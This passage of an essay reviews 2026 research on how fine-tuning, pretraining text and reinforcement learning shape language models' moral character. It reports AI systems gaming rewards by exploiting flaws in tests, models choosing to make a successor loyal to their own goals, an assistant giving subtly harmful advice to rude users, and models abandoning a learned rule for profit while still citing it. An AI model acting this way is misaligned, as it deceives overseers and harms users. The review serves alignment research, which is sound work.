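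The cause is still in dispute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the effect may be forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of the safety training and patterns from pretraining reappear. They found that the harmlessness of a base model's answers to particular questions correlated modestly with that of the misaligned model's answers, at about 0.3 on average.

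They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on them. The most unpopular answers made a model broadly misaligned, and the most popular ones did so to a lesser degree. This is hard to explain purely in terms of character, because people who write popular chemistry answers are not usually malicious. The two explanations are compatible, since further training of any kind might weaken the assistant's character while the content of the examples determines which character replaces it.

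### Narrow training in good behaviour

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of their test requests. They wrote four constitutions for it, three of them based respectively on consequentialism, Kant's ethics and virtue ethics. The fourth described an agent that takes its goals from humans and defers to them, and drew on Aristotle's notorious account of naturally subordinate people. Another model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite bad answers, and the rewritten answers became training examples.

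Del Pinal and colleagues trained some versions of the model on 500 examples about many kinds of harm, and others on 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. They removed examples from the narrow sets that also involved a kind of harm they wanted to test separately, such as misinformation. All the versions also trained on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness. The narrow versions were less safe than the broad ones but much safer than the original model, including on the kinds of harm missing from their training. Even the worst narrow version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

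A model could do well on this test by learning to refuse anything that sounds bad, without adopting an ethical outlook. To check, Del Pinal and colleagues tested the models on 360 statements, such as that one should always follow moral rules whatever the consequences. The models' answers mostly matched the outlook of their own constitution, even after narrow training. The consequentialist models' answers became more utilitarian, and the Kantian models' answers became less utilitarian. The results for the subordinate models were less clear, and the original model's answers already favored virtue ethics. So the models learned more than refusal, though the questions only show which principles a model endorses when asked.

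Five hundred answers about harassment could hardly teach a network Kant's ethics from scratch. The network must have already learned what Kantians think, and the examples made the assistant more like a Kantian.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report something similar in a much larger experiment at OpenAI. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests, and clearly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was about 9 points. In another version, the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that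 measured whether it cheated on impossible programming tasks.

Training rewarded good conduct in conversations, and the good conduct spread to very different situations. This is evidence that moral training generalises, but not that success at ordinary tasks leads to morality.

### Reading about machines and people

The character that later training selects also depends on the text the network was pretrained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only what the training text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

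The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
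|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Models evidently inherit stories about dangerous machines, and adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Later training reduced the differences between the models but didn't eliminate them. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on stories about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily suppress a pattern that the network represents clearly. The choices were all hypothetical,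 so these results are better evidence of how the network predicts an AI would act than of how the network itself would act with real power.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the documents a model is trained on can also change what it learns from later examples. Two models trained on the same examples of good behaviour took on different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about the principles an AI should follow.

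Training on stories about humans can also change how a model behaves as an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to write 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, and then gives advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. Another model then played a user talking to the trained assistant about everyday problems. The assistant gave harmful advice 16 per cent of the time when the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained on only the harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice about 1 per cent of the time.

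The assistant also picked up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator describes the helper's fingers pausing over the keys as if the air had thickened. After training on these stories, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

When helpful characters had one strange habit and dismissive characters another, the assistant mostly took on the helpful characters' habit. It also picked up more from characters at universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. So the network seems to represent the assistant as rather like a helpful graduate of an elite university. That description probably also fits a disproportionate number of published moral philosophers.

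*Story Imprinting* suggests these results may conflict with the persona selection model. The assistant in these experiments was writing stories on request, and writing about a saboteur doesn't make someone a saboteur. If training examples only changed the network's idea of the assistant, these stories should have made the assistant a storyteller. The results still fit well with the looser idea that an assistant takes on traits from similar people in the text.

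### Choosing among human patterns

In most of these experiments, training moved the assistant towards a kind of character that already exists in human writing, such as a saboteur, a Kantian or a trustworthy machine. The optimistic argument depends on a different process, since Singer and Ayala were trying to explain how creatures without any moral philosophy came to have it. A network that becomes more Kantian after being trained on a few hundred answers is more like a student choosing a philosophy that other people have already written down.

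Training on a narrow task can also improve a model's other abilities without changing its character, because those abilities use some of the same weights as the task. A model that gets better at spotting contradictions this way may argue better about ethics, but its premises still come from the text it was trained on.

A model playing a thoughtful character may also combine arguments from human writing in ways that nobody has tried, as philosophers do. This could lead to moral discoveries, if there are any to make, but they would build on human reflection.

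A more direct test would be to pretrain a model on text with the moral language removed, reward it for solving problems, and check its output for any question about whether a task is right. Of these studies, Tice and colleagues' experiment with a filtered model comes closest, but the filter removed discussion of AI. Removing moral language would be much harder, because people moralise about nearly everything.

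### Does long training on tasks wear the inheritance away?

The persona selection model suggests that rewarding correct answers should have little effect on a model's moral character. Kind and cruel people can both solve equations, so a correct solution is weak evidence about the writer's character. The model therefore gives no reason to expect such training to increase concern for others, and little reason to expect it to reduce that concern.

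In reinforcement learning, models sometimes get the reward without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in a program's tests. This is called reward hacking, and a character who does it may well be dishonest in other ways. Betley and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking led to broad misalignment.

One possible defence is to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking is innocent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 artificial documents describing a world where people had come to see reward hacking as useful for safety research. The documents did not stop the misalignment from spreading. Giving an innocent reason in the request itself worked in the experiment with insecure code, so a model's prompt may matter more than what it has read about the world in general.

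How far a habit spreads also depends on where the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a chatbot that was rewarded for creature metaphors while playing a nerdy character and then began mentioning goblins in other conversations. They fine-tuned 120 models and found that habits tended to spread further when models learned them in a context close to their default character. They also tried a penalty for drifting away from a chosen character, similar to the KL penalty described earlier. The penalty cut reward hacking after reinforcement learning from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, and the model still became more accurate.

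Even without cheating, a habit that training does not reward may fade. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented egalitarian Charter for choosing which of five ships to send on a trading run. Before learning the task, some models read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter even when another ship would be more profitable. They then learned from 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the training examples instead favoured profit over the Charter, it followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time.

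Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. The model that now usually chose profit retained its knowledge of the Charter, and its answers about its values still put rules ahead of profit about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning. The Charter and profit still always agreed during training, so the reward never favoured one over the other. In a model that had learned from worked examples, the documents had raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 per cent. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 per cent. When the model could reason before it answered, the documents' effect shrank only slightly over 256 training steps. The model often mentioned the Charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

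Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what pessimists fear, because the models kept the knowledge but became less disposed to act on it. But the Charter was an invented rulebook that the models had only recently been trained on. Ordinary human decency appears throughout the pretraining data and is probably much more firmly established. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that new fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. This also fits the finding that reinforcement learning barely changed OLMo-3's persona vectors.

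The 2026 evidence does not cover the very long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that leading developers now do. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists whether good behaviour survives such training as an important open question. Anthropic says in *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it did not test whether its improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some reasoning models contributed less than other models in public goods games, which might be an early sign that this training erodes good behaviour, but the two groups differed in too many ways to tell.

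Developers can also keep renewing what models inherit from human writing, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that devoting a small part of reinforcement learning to good conduct may be enough to make a difference. They train for good conduct directly rather than relying on spillover. Anthropic uses its 20,000-word constitution for Claude in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values that include honesty and care.
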